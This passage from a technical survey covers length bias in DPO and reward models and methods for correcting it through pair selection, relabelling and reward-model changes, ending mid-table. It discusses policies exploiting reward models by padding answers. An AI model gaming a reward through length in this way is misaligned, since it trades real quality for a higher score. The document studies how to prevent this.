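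The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because training changes the model's parameters and not the probabilities directly. A change in the parameters alters a response's probability in proportion to that probability, and this cancels the ratio. Differentiating with respect to the log-probabilities shows the cancellation:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

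The two responses therefore have equal weight, whatever their lengths. With an average token probability of 0.5, the original ratio would be about $10^{30}$ for responses of 300 and 200 tokens, which can't describe their relative influence on training. The length sensitivity more plausibly comes from the number of token terms in the gradient.

Liu, Bai and colleagues trained six models with DPO on UltraFeedback, and all six gave longer answers on AlpacaEval 2, by 8% to 41%. But the chosen responses in that dataset tend to be longer than the rejected ones, so the labels could be the cause. Their corrected loss, LD-DPO, reduces the influence of tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. Ignoring those tokens entirely gave worse results than keeping part of their influence, which suggests that some of the extra text carried useful information about quality.

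Other results also suggest that token sums aren't the whole explanation. Llama3-8B-Instruct's responses lengthened from 326 to 393 tokens in that study, but Lu and colleagues found almost no change, from 421 to 422, after DPO on the same dataset. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected training pairs by the difference in implicit reward. Dividing the reward by length didn't improve the selection, and selecting by length alone did much worse, so the sum contains information besides length.

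### How a gap of a few tokens can double the output

Park and colleagues report that chosen responses were only 3.9 tokens longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 2.7 tokens longer in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Yet after DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as the responses in the data. On HH-RLHF, most of the growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

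The implicit reward seems to go wrong on responses unlike those in the training data. It had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained model's answers. Checking it only on the training pairs would not have revealed the dependence on length.

Some of that correlation is probably automatic, though. When a model writes a response, it tends to pick tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. The expected log-ratio at each step is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the sum tends to rise with length whatever the model has learned. The figures also pool different prompts. For both reasons, the doubling in answer length is better evidence than the correlation.

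The doubling may not need a flaw in the loss at all, because a small $\beta$ lets the best policy drift far from the reference model. If both responses come from the reference model and reward differences are small, a first-order approximation gives

$$\text{increase in average length} \approx \frac{\text{average length gap in the pairs}}{\beta}$$

The length gap is approximately the covariance of reward and length, and the best policy shifts the average length by that covariance divided by $\beta$. A gap of 3.9 tokens would therefore increase the average by about 39 tokens when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 78 when it is 0.05. HH-RLHF responses average under 80 tokens, so an increase of 78 would roughly double their length. Park and colleagues also found that smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers.

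The approximation is only a rough guide. For UltraFeedback's gap of about 68 tokens, it predicts an increase of 680 tokens with $\beta$ at 0.1, but Lu and colleagues' Tulu2 model gained 110. UltraFeedback's pairs come from other models, and training usually stops well short of the best policy. The same calculation applies if the longer responses were actually better, so a large increase in length doesn't prove that the labels were biased.

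Amplification can also occur without any difference in length. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback responses, using names that signalled gender and race, and simulated annotators who favoured some of those names. Between otherwise equal responses, the average annotator would pick the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. After DPO, a model that started out balanced used that kind of name 96% of the time.

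To isolate the loss's effect on length, the auditor can balance the pairs so that the longer response wins half the time at every length gap and for every type of prompt. The auditor then trains one model on these pairs with DPO and another with a loss that corrects for token count. If only the DPO model's answers get longer, the DPO loss is probably a source of the length dependence. Without balancing, the same result would be ambiguous, because the corrected loss may also counteract a length preference in the labels.

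### Growth over repeated rounds

Each round of on-policy training starts from the previous round's longer answers, so a modest length dependence can compound. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, using openchat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round used the two top-ranked responses to each prompt in an existing dataset. In later rounds, the latest version of the model wrote both responses and a reward model labelled them.

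The model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,376 characters before training and 2,058 after the first round. Without a length penalty, they reached about 5,600 characters by the third round, roughly four times the original length. The length-controlled win rate was then 12%, down from 17.7% before training, although the raw win rate was far higher. The study elsewhere lists 45.5% for unpenalised iterative DPO, presumably from an earlier round. With a length penalty from the second round on, the third-round answers averaged 2,045 characters and the length-controlled win rate reached 50.5%.

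Two features of the procedure could cause the compounding. Longer answers usually vary more in length, so the same per-token preference for length determines more labels in the next round. Each round also used the latest model as the new reference, so the penalty for drifting from the reference no longer kept answers near their original length.

Resetting the reference seems to matter less on its own. When Lu and colleagues repeatedly updated the reference model while training on UltraFeedback, Tulu2's answers averaged 400 tokens, compared with 372 after ordinary DPO, and Llama3's became slightly shorter. New responses and labels in each round may therefore drive the rapid growth, although the two studies used different models and settings. Iterative DPO doesn't always produce growth on this scale. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), it ended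 with answers of only 1,709 characters.

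## Changing the pairs before training

If an audit traces the length dependence at least partly to the labels, the developer can correct the pairs before any model trains on them. The mildest corrections are to discard pairs or choose different ones from the same samples. More intrusive ones are to add pairs, change labels, rewrite responses, or change the instructions the model follows when writing them. Every correction needs a target for how often the longer response wins, and this is rarely 50%. In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, the target was about 56% because the longer response was often better.

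### Discarding pairs

Length balancing discards pairs until the chosen response is longer by a given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount. Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs by length gap into bins ten tokens wide. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer more often than 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until both groups were the same size.

Balancing removes little data. With a longer-wins rate $p$ above one half, it keeps at most a share $2(1-p)$ of the pairs, which is 89% for WebGPT, 81% for Stack and 74% for RLCD. The loss in accuracy is more significant, as the table shows. A related method, in the third row, trains only on pairs where an earlier reward model had low confidence, in case the easy pairs are the source of the length shortcut. The method in the last row adds pairs instead of removing them and is discussed again below.

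| Reward model's accuracy, and its within-prompt correlation with length | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length balancing | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the length dependence but left the reward model right only 52.6% of the time, which is close to chance. Losing about a tenth of the data seems too small a change to explain this. More likely, the standard reward model had learned little besides length. Balancing worked better on Stack, where the reward model was still right 62% of the time and the chat model trained against it wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 before training. Simulated raters preferred this chat model's answers to those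 of the standard PPO model 57% of the time.

RLCD's correlation barely changed, but that isn't necessarily a failure. The reward model may have learned to distinguish substantive replies from dismissive ones, and substantive replies tend to be longer even when the training pairs are balanced.

Full balancing can also overshoot. In the invented audit, the longer response won 589 of 950 pairs, so balancing would discard 228 of those wins. Among pairs with equal content, the longer response would then win only about 46% of the time, and a model trained on them would learn to slightly favor shorter responses. A smaller cut avoids this. In the audit, being longer added an estimated 0.27 to a response's log-odds of winning. Discarding a random 24% of the longer response's wins lowers those log-odds by $-\ln(0.76) = 0.27$, whatever the content of the two responses. This removes about 139 pairs and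 leaves a longer-wins rate of 55.5%, almost exactly the target.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use another partial correction. If $f_+$ is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, and $f_-$ is the rest, they sample the first group at the rate

$$\hat f_+ = \frac{e^{f_+/\tau}}{e^{f_+/\tau} + e^{f_-/\tau}}$$

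A share of 62% becomes 56% when the temperature $\tau$ is 1 and approaches 50% as $\tau$ grows. When $\tau$ is below about 0.5, the formula makes the imbalance worse, so the value needs checking. The ablation removed both this sampling and a length penalty in the reward model's loss, so it doesn't isolate the sampling's effect.

### Limiting length when choosing the rejected response

A developer with many samples per prompt can pick better-matched pairs instead of discarding finished ones. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024, *Dr. SoW*) sampled 32 responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took the highest-scoring one as chosen. They then filtered the others by a length threshold and drew the rejected response at random from those that remained.

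Drawing the rejected response at random helps even without the threshold. Under the normal approximation used earlier for best-and-worst pairs, the average reward gap between the best of 32 responses and the worst is 4.1 standard deviations, but the gap between the best and a random other response is only 2.1. The expected length gap also falls by about half.

Even with the threshold, answers grew longer with some labellers. Before training, the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,899 characters. Training on labels from ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, reduced the average to 1,651. Xu and colleagues' own labeller scores a response by how much more probable it is under a well-aligned model than under a weaker one. With that labeller the average rose to 2,008, and to 2,850 when they added safety guidelines to its prompt. Every run used the same samples and built pairs the same way,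 so the labeller probably caused the difference. Because every run also used the threshold, the comparison can't show how much more the answers would have grown without it.

Matching responses on length may not correct a model's existing bias towards long answers, because pairs of equal length carry almost no information about how much length should count. Balanced pairs with large length gaps in both directions can reduce that bias. Matching is therefore best for preventing a new bias, when samples are plentiful and the starting model's answers are already about the right length.

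### Adding pairs from other prompts

Random pairing keeps the original pairs and adds easy ones. For each prompt, Singhal and colleagues marked the rejected response as preferred over a chosen response to another prompt. The rejected response should win because it addresses the prompt, even if the other is better written. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so the longer response in an added pair is usually the one marked worse.

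This was their only data change that reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. The effect on the trained chat models was less consistent. On WebGPT, answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and simulated raters liked them about as much. On Stack, length stayed the same and raters preferred the new answers 58% of the time. On RLCD, answers averaged 112 tokens instead of 94, and raters preferred them only 44% of the time, even though the reward model's correlation with length had fallen by a third.

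In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two responses and four borrowed from other prompts. This gives 14 new pairs per prompt. In eight, one of the prompt's own responses beats a borrowed one. The other six pair two borrowed responses and count as ties. Winners and losers in the new pairs have the same mix of lengths, headings and stock phrases, because only relevance to the prompt decides which response wins. The developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which shortcuts the labels contain.

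Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The dataset still grew from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

Liu and colleagues then used the ordinary and the retrained reward model to label responses from one chat model, Gemma-2-9b-it, so the results are good evidence about same-generator pairs. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the ordinary model's picks averaged 2,992 characters and the retrained model's averaged 1,770. They also paired the best and worst of five responses and trained Gemma on those pairs with DPO. Gemma's answers averaged 2,416 characters with the ordinary model's labels and 1,723 with the retrained model's, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the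 ties made almost no difference.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the enlarged dataset removes any effect of features that don't depend on the prompt. This claim is too strong, because the original pairs are still in the data, and the chosen response is longer in about 60% of them. A reward model could fit both the original and the added pairs by checking relevance first and then preferring the longer of two relevant responses. Both responses in a same-generator pair are normally relevant, so this rule would leave the length bias intact for those pairs. The experiments suggest that the reward model didn't learn this rule, or didn't learn it fully, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

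The method also assumes that every rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt. That assumption fails for safety data, where the rejected response may be instructions for making a weapon, and a response borrowed from another prompt, such as a cake recipe, would be better. Accuracy on reasoning problems in the RewardBench benchmark also fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, although the average over all categories rose by 3.5 points.

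### Penalising length in the labels

When a reward model supplies the labels, the developer can subtract a charge for length before ranking the responses. Chen and colleagues do this in DICE, where the score is the implicit reward minus $\alpha$ times the number of characters:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y;\alpha) = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \alpha\,\lvert y\rvert$$

For each candidate $\alpha$, they pair the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses to every prompt and compute the average length gap. They keep the value that brings this average closest to zero:

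$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\min_\alpha \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lvert y_w\rvert - \lvert y_l\rvert\big]\Big|$$

A simple random search is enough to find $\alpha$, and it takes little compute because each new value only requires ranking the same responses again. In the first round, an $\alpha$ of 0.023 changed the average length gap from 1,031 characters to −21.

A balanced average doesn't make the individual labels right, though. Take three invented responses to one prompt:

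| Invented response | Reward | Length (characters) | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1,200 | 2.4 |
| B | 24 | 800 | 5.6 |
| C | 20 | 500 | 8.5 |

Without the penalty, A is the chosen response and C the rejected one. The penalty completely reverses the order. At this $\alpha$, it subtracts 2.3 points of reward for every 100 characters, so A's 700 extra characters add 16.1 points to its penalty, more than the 10 points of reward they gained. The new label is better if those characters are padding, but if they contain a step the user needs, the penalty has replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

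A second prompt has a padded response of 1,200 characters that scores 45 and a concise, equally informative one of 500 characters that scores 20. After the penalty they score 17.4 and 8.5, so the padded response is still preferred. The length gap is −700 for the first prompt and +700 for the second, so the average is zero. If A's extra step was necessary, both labels are wrong.

The same penalty per character applies to every prompt, even though translating one word and planning a week in Rome call for answers of very different lengths. A developer can reduce the problem by searching for a separate $\alpha$ for each type of prompt and having people read a sample of the pairs whose labels changed.

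Even so, the crude version helped. Chen and colleagues trained a Zephyr model on these pairs alone, with three penalty settings. With no penalty, its answers averaged 2,570 characters and its length-controlled win rate was 13.3%. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.023 shortened the answers to 2,109 characters and raised the win rate to 18.9%. Doubling $\alpha$ cut the answers to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%, so most of the gain disappeared. When half of the training pairs came from an older dataset, the win rate was 15.9% with no penalty, 19.0% with $\alpha$ at 0.023, and 14.9% with $\alpha$ doubled. Too strong a penalty can therefore give about as low a win rate as no penalty, though three values are too few to show that a zero average gap is the best target.

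Penalised labelling suits repeated on-policy rounds, where a reward model already scores many responses and the right penalty may change as answers get longer. It doesn't work for human labels that come without scores.

### Writing counterfactual pairs

Kim and colleagues also used the length rewrites from their causal test, described earlier, to build new training pairs. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A to about the length of B while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, the rewritten A and B become a new training pair, with B as the chosen response.

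A second kind of pair keeps length about the same and changes the content. GPT-4o-mini removes details from a response or replaces facts in it, and the original always counts as better. Kim and colleagues ended up with about 199,000 pairs of the first kind and 214,000 of the second.

They tested the result on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The original reward model matched the human preference in 25% of these pairs, and full retraining on the new pairs raised this to 49%. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights left it at 25%.

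It is unclear how much of this is better judgement. Retraining may have replaced the length bias with something close to guessing, since a model that chose at random would also score about 50%. On RewardBench, where chance is also 50%, the retrained reward model scored between 49% and 53% in every category, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49%.

The chat models trained against these reward models give stronger evidence of a benefit. Replacing the original reward model with the retrained one cut the average answer from 2,048 to 1,118 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% and the raw win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%. Shorter answers alone can't explain these gains, because a chat model trained against another length-corrected reward model wrote answers of about the same length and won far less often. The retrained reward model may have learned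 something useful that RewardBench doesn't measure.

The drawback for same-generator data is that the method makes the pairs mixed-generator. In every pair of the second kind, the original is preferred to GPT-4o-mini's version, so a reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style instead of comparing content. Rewriting both responses would remove this cue, for the same reason that Reber and colleagues rewrite twice, but it would double the cost of an already expensive method. Counterfactual pairs are worth that cost when length and content are so entangled that few natural pairs separate them.

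### Preserving the mix of preferred features

A small bias can compound over several rounds of on-policy training. Preference Feature Preservation (PFP) tries to prevent this by keeping the mix of features that people preferred in the original data constant. GPT-4o first reads human-labelled pairs and infers which features decided each choice in five areas, such as style and tone. The style features are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. A classifier then predicts suitable features for each new prompt, and an adjustment step makes their overall shares match the original data.

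The adjustment is needed because the classifier assigns common features too often. Format was the deciding style feature in 36% of the original pairs. The classifier alone would have assigned it to 44% of new prompts, and the adjustment brought this to 35%. GPT-4o turns the assigned features into two differently worded system prompts, and the model writes one response under each. The different prompts mean these are not strictly same-generator pairs, but the labeller still compares the two responses, so the prompts' wording doesn't determine the label.

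*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* compared the method with two length penalties over four rounds of training:

| Method | Average answer (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO with penalised labels | 1,689 | 12.2% |
| Iterative DPO with a penalty in the DPO loss | 1,613 | 13.1% |
| PFP | 1,187 | 15.2% |

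The comparison unfairly favors PFP. Its starting model's answers averaged 1,135 characters, while those of the model used for the other three methods averaged 1,409. PFP's labels came from the implicit reward and the others' from PairRM. PFP also used a $\beta$ ten times as large as iterative DPO's, and a larger $\beta$ keeps a model closer to its reference. SPA is a fairer comparison because it is an iterative method with the same kind of labels and the same $\beta$ as PFP. SPA's answers grew from 1,409 to 2,412 characters, while PFP's grew by only 52, so PFP's system prompts and feature mix do seem to limit length.

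The system prompts are probably the main reason the answers stayed short. When the researchers assigned features at random, the answers were still only 1,211 characters long. Matching the original mix of features mainly raised the win rate, from 11.6% to 15.2%.

The weak result for penalised labels is also only limited evidence against DICE. The researchers sampled two responses per prompt rather than 16, so the gap to correct was probably smaller. They also chose $\alpha$ from three values based on the length of the trained model's answers, rather than searching for the value that balanced the pairs. After one round, the strongest of the three penalties produced the longest answers, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise.

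PFP makes sense when a developer trusts the original human preferences and plans several rounds of training. If those preferences already contain a length bias, perhaps recorded as a liking for "depth", the method will preserve it.

### Using the same methods for formatting and hedging

Most of these corrections extend to formatting, but hedging is harder because its value depends on whether the answer is right.

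| Method | Formatting | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding pairs | Works with a count of markup | Works within groups matched on correctness |
| Limits on the rejected response | Works if enough samples remain | Works if enough samples remain |
| Pairs from other prompts | Plausible, without naming the feature | Plausible, but doesn't teach when to hedge |
| Penalised labels | Possible, with a charge per mark | Poor fit |
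| Counterfactual pairs | Cheap, since a script can remove markup | Good fit if the correct answer is known |
| PFP | Format is one of its features | Only indirectly, through tone |

Correcting several features at once uses up data quickly. If a quarter of 31 remaining samples are close enough in length to the chosen response, and half of those have similar formatting, about four candidates are left before matching on hedging. Pairs from other prompts avoid this problem and are the better choice when the developer can't list the shortcuts. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses. Their retrained reward model favored the phrase less than an ordinary one did, although they had not specified the phrase as a feature to correct.

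Formatting is the easiest feature to isolate. A script can delete the asterisks and bullet marks from a response without changing a word, so no second model leaves its style in the text. The developer can label the two versions as a tie, which means training on the pair once in each direction. With $\Delta$ as the difference in reward, the loss is then

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

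and it is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero, when the reward model is indifferent to the markup. Ties should be limited to prompts where the layout really doesn't matter.

For questions with known answers, the ranking that Fein and colleagues propose gives better labels for hedging. The developer writes each answer with and without the hedge, then marks the direct version as chosen when the answer is correct and the hedged version as chosen when it is wrong. If there are equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, hedging alone doesn't predict which version was chosen, and a reward model can fit the labels only by distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Questions that ask for advice or opinion have no answer key, so people would have to judge how much confidence each answer deserves. A tie would be the wrong label for either kind of question, as would a fixed bonus for each hedge, which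 would offset a labeller's dislike of hedging but also reward doubt about settled facts.

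## Changing the reward model

If changing the pairs doesn't remove the length dependence, as with RLCD, the developer can correct the reward model itself. Most methods for doing so treat a reward as the sum of a quality part and a length part:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(\lvert y\rvert)$$

The developer estimates $b$, discards it and keeps $q$. Fuller answers are often longer, so $b$ can include some real quality, which the developer then discards too.

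### A length term in the loss

The simplest method adds a linear length term to the Bradley-Terry loss and drops it after training:

$$-\log\sigma\big(q(x,y_w)-q(x,y_l)+\gamma\,(\lvert y_w\rvert-\lvert y_l\rvert)\big)$$

When $\gamma$ is positive, the extra term accounts for some of the longer responses' wins, so training pushes $q$ less toward rewarding length. The method assumes that every token is worth the same, whatever the prompt.

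Learning $\gamma$ together with $q$ is unreliable, because a neural reward model can also track length. Adding 0.001 per token to $q$ and subtracting 0.001 from $\gamma$ leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the developer can't determine from any number of pairs how to divide the length effect between them. The developer has to fix the length term in advance or restrict what $q$ can learn.

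An audit can supply the fixed value. In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, being longer added an estimated 0.27 to a response's log-odds of being preferred, after accounting for content. During training, the developer could replace the linear term with a fixed 0.27 added to the log-odds of the longer response. $q$ would then still include any advantage that longer responses have because their content is better.

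Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not test their own length penalty separately, as noted earlier.

### A second model that absorbs the shortcut

Shen and colleagues restrict the split by using two models of very different size. Their method, a product of experts, multiplies the two models' scores. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for each pair the method amounts to minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta s_{\text{main}} + \Delta s_{\text{bias}}\big)$$

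where each $\Delta s$ is one expert's log-score for the chosen response minus its log-score for the rejected one. The main expert has 7 billion parameters. The bias expert has 560 million and a higher learning rate, and it reads text blurred by random noise. It should therefore pick up easy patterns quickly and miss most of the meaning. Once it ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 2, the pair's weight in the main expert's training falls from 0.5 to 0.12 (if the main expert is still undecided). The developer discards the bias expert before reinforcement learning.

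This loss does not include length, so the method relies on the bias expert learning length and little else. Shen and colleagues' figures cast doubt on that. In tests with BLOOMZ models, the bias expert matched about 67% of the labels in HH-RLHF, within a point of the main expert. Always picking the longer response would match only 51% or 52% of them, by the estimate given earlier. The bias expert must therefore have learned more than length, and some of what the developer discards may be good judgement.

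The method still limited growth in length. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, the average answer of an Alpaca chat model grew from 513 to 689 (apparently characters). With the main expert as the reward model, it grew to 586. Human annotators gave the chat model trained with the main expert a score of 57.5% against the one trained with the ordinary reward model, counting ties as half. The pooled rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for the BLOOMZ reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for the LLaMA reward model.

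### Two outputs, one for length

*ODIN* (2024) deals with length explicitly. Its reward model has two outputs, or heads, that read the same internal features. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the quality head $r^Q$ and the length head $r^L$. Two further terms separate them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{length}} = \lvert\rho(r^Q,\lvert y\rvert)\rvert - \rho(r^L,\lvert y\rvert), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{orth}} = \lvert W_Q W_L^{\top}\rvert$$

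Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights of the two heads. The first term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. The second pushes the heads to use perpendicular directions in the features. Normalising the weights prevents the trivial solution of setting $W_Q$ to zero. After training, the developer keeps only the quality head.

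ODIN trained its reward model on OpenAssistant, a dataset of replies written by people. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. ODIN then trained Vicuna-7B against the quality head with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning method. Among policies averaging at least 210 tokens, GPT-4 scored those trained with ODIN higher than ordinary ones of the same length, even though the ordinary ones had received more tuning. Human raters also preferred the ODIN policies at the three lengths tested.

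ODIN assumes that quality is uncorrelated with length, which is often false. It also has a loophole that matters for pairs sampled from one model. It computes the correlation between reward and length separately over the chosen and rejected responses in a batch, so it mostly compares responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. The reward model can therefore cancel the correlation by scoring every response slightly lower when the prompt calls for a long answer, while still favoring the longer response in each pair.

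Suppose two responses to one prompt have 100 and 120 tokens and rewards of 1.00 and 1.15. Two responses to another prompt have 400 and 420 tokens and rewards of 0.99 and 1.14. The pooled correlation between length and reward is exactly zero, even though the longer response gets the higher reward in both pairs. Computing the correlation from differences within pairs would capture this preference for longer responses.

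### Learning the shape of the length effect

A linear correlation can also miss a curved relationship. FiMi-RM, the method of Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, estimates the curve in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire a length bias.
2. Train a tiny network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict the reward from length alone.
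3. Continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with a penalty on the correlation between its rewards and the tiny network's predictions:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{BT}} + \lvert\rho(r,\hat r)\rvert$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward predicted from length. In the third stage, training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the tiny network can track any remaining bias.

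On HH-RLHF, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore reduce the scores of long responses to correct for a length bonus they never received.

Zhao and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses from one chat model. With Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% and shortened the average answer from 638 to 543 characters. ODIN reached 71.4%. With GRPO, the improvement over an ordinary reward model was larger, from 58.8% to 67.4%.

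It is less clear that the curve caused the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the tiny network with a straight line, the best-of-eight win rate was still 71.7%. Another curved model did slightly worse than the line, at 71.4%, and a polynomial did much worse, at 67.1%. Differences of a point are too small to mean much on a benchmark of 805 prompts. The fit also pools responses to different prompts, so FiMi-RM has the same loophole as ODIN.

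### Why accuracy rises on one side and falls on the other

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a length correction works, because the test labels usually favour longer responses too. Splitting the test pairs by which response is longer is more informative. In an extreme case from *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one uncorrected reward model was right in 96% of pairs where the chosen response was longer by at least 100 words, but in 9% of pairs where the rejected response was longer by that much.

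The split also shows how often a reward model picks the longer response. If the chosen response is longer in a share $p$ of pairs, and accuracy is $a_C$ in those pairs and $a_R$ in the rest, that rate is

$$p\,a_C + (1-p)(1-a_R)$$

| Test set and reward model | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, rejected longer | Picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (chosen longer in 66%): ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | about 78% |
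| OpenAssistant: ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | about 73% |
| HH-RLHF subset (chosen longer in 58%): ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | about 65% |
| HH-RLHF subset: ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | about 63% |
| HH-RLHF subset: FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | about 57% |

A correction that only lowers the scores of longer responses can switch the reward model's preference from the longer response to the shorter one, but not the reverse. It therefore raises accuracy on pairs where the shorter response was chosen and lowers it on pairs where the longer one was chosen, unless the reward model also gets better at judging content.

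On HH-RLHF, FiMi-RM lost about 4.1% of all pairs on one side of the split and gained 3.7% on the other, so the two nearly cancel. Zhao and colleagues argue that the losses show the reward model stopped relying on a shortcut. That is partly right, but the longer response was presumably better in some of the lost pairs. An auditor would have to repeat the split on pairs with equal content to find out how many.

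ODIN still ranks the longer response higher in 73% of the OpenAssistant pairs, although its pooled correlation with length is almost zero. The loophole could explain this, but so could real differences in quality, because a reward model is more consistent than people on close cases. By the same reasoning, FiMi-RM may have overcorrected slightly, because it ranks the longer response higher no more often than the labellers did.

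### Comparing prompts instead of responses

The reward should depend on length when the user asks for a short answer. Cai and colleagues therefore try to teach the reward model what length instructions mean, using a response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model. They supplement the ordinary comparisons of two responses to one prompt with examples that compare two prompts for one response.

Take an invented pair in which the chosen response has 150 words and the rejected one has 90. The method adds two examples:

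- The chosen response appears with the original prompt and with the same prompt plus "use 100 words or less". It breaks the limit, so the version with the original prompt should score higher.
- The rejected response appears with the original prompt and with the same prompt plus "use 120 words or less". It keeps to the limit, so the version with the instruction should score higher.

With $x^1$ as the prompt whose limit the chosen response breaks and $x^2$ as the one whose limit the rejected response meets, the added loss is

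$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x^1,y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x^2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training also continues on the original pairs. A script can write the instructions, so the method needs no other language model, as Cai and colleagues point out. The method also can't introduce a second model's style, because both sides of each new example contain the same response.

The second kind of example assumes, oddly, that the same response is better when it meets an extra instruction than when that instruction is absent. But these examples are needed, because a reward model trained with only the first kind can learn that any length instruction lowers the score. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, accuracy on a test of length instructions fell below 50%. With both kinds, it was between 85% and 93% for the three instruction-tuned models.

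It is less obvious why this should reduce length bias on prompts without a length instruction. One possible reason is that ordinary reward models make little use of the prompt. When Cai and colleagues replaced prompts with unrelated ones, their uncorrected reward models still scored the same response higher in more than 85% of pairs. A reward model can't fit the new examples without using the prompt, because only the prompts differ.

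To measure the benefit, they had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better response longer and once with it shorter. A reward model that judged by length alone would score 50%.

| Accuracy on rewritten pairs | Ordinary | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on OpenAssistant: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Trained on OpenAssistant: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |
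| Trained on HH-RLHF: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Trained on HH-RLHF: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.1% | 64.1% | 69.2% |

The gains were much smaller with HH-RLHF, the closer of the two datasets to same-generator data. For Qwen, the advantage over ODIN almost disappeared.

In a PPO test, replacing the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B reward model cut the average answer length from 597 to 277 words and raised the win rate against the starting model from 40% to 49%. The GPT-4o judge's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion, so part of that gain may reflect shorter answers.

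The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, but 40% of the new examples gave more than 60% of the improvement. With format instructions in place of word limits, the method also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice answers in varied formats from 82.4% to 89.3%.

### Subtracting a fitted curve from a finished reward model

Retraining is sometimes impossible, for instance when the developer uses someone else's reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores instead. They collect rewards and lengths for many responses and fit a smooth curve by LOESS, which estimates the typical reward at each length from a straight line through nearby points. They then subtract the curve's value from each reward:

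$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat b(\lvert y\rvert)$$

This assumes that average response quality is the same at every length, so that the whole curve is bias. The following invented example, in which both responses answer the same prompt, shows how much that assumption matters.

| Invented example | Response A (320 tokens) | Response B (180 tokens) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
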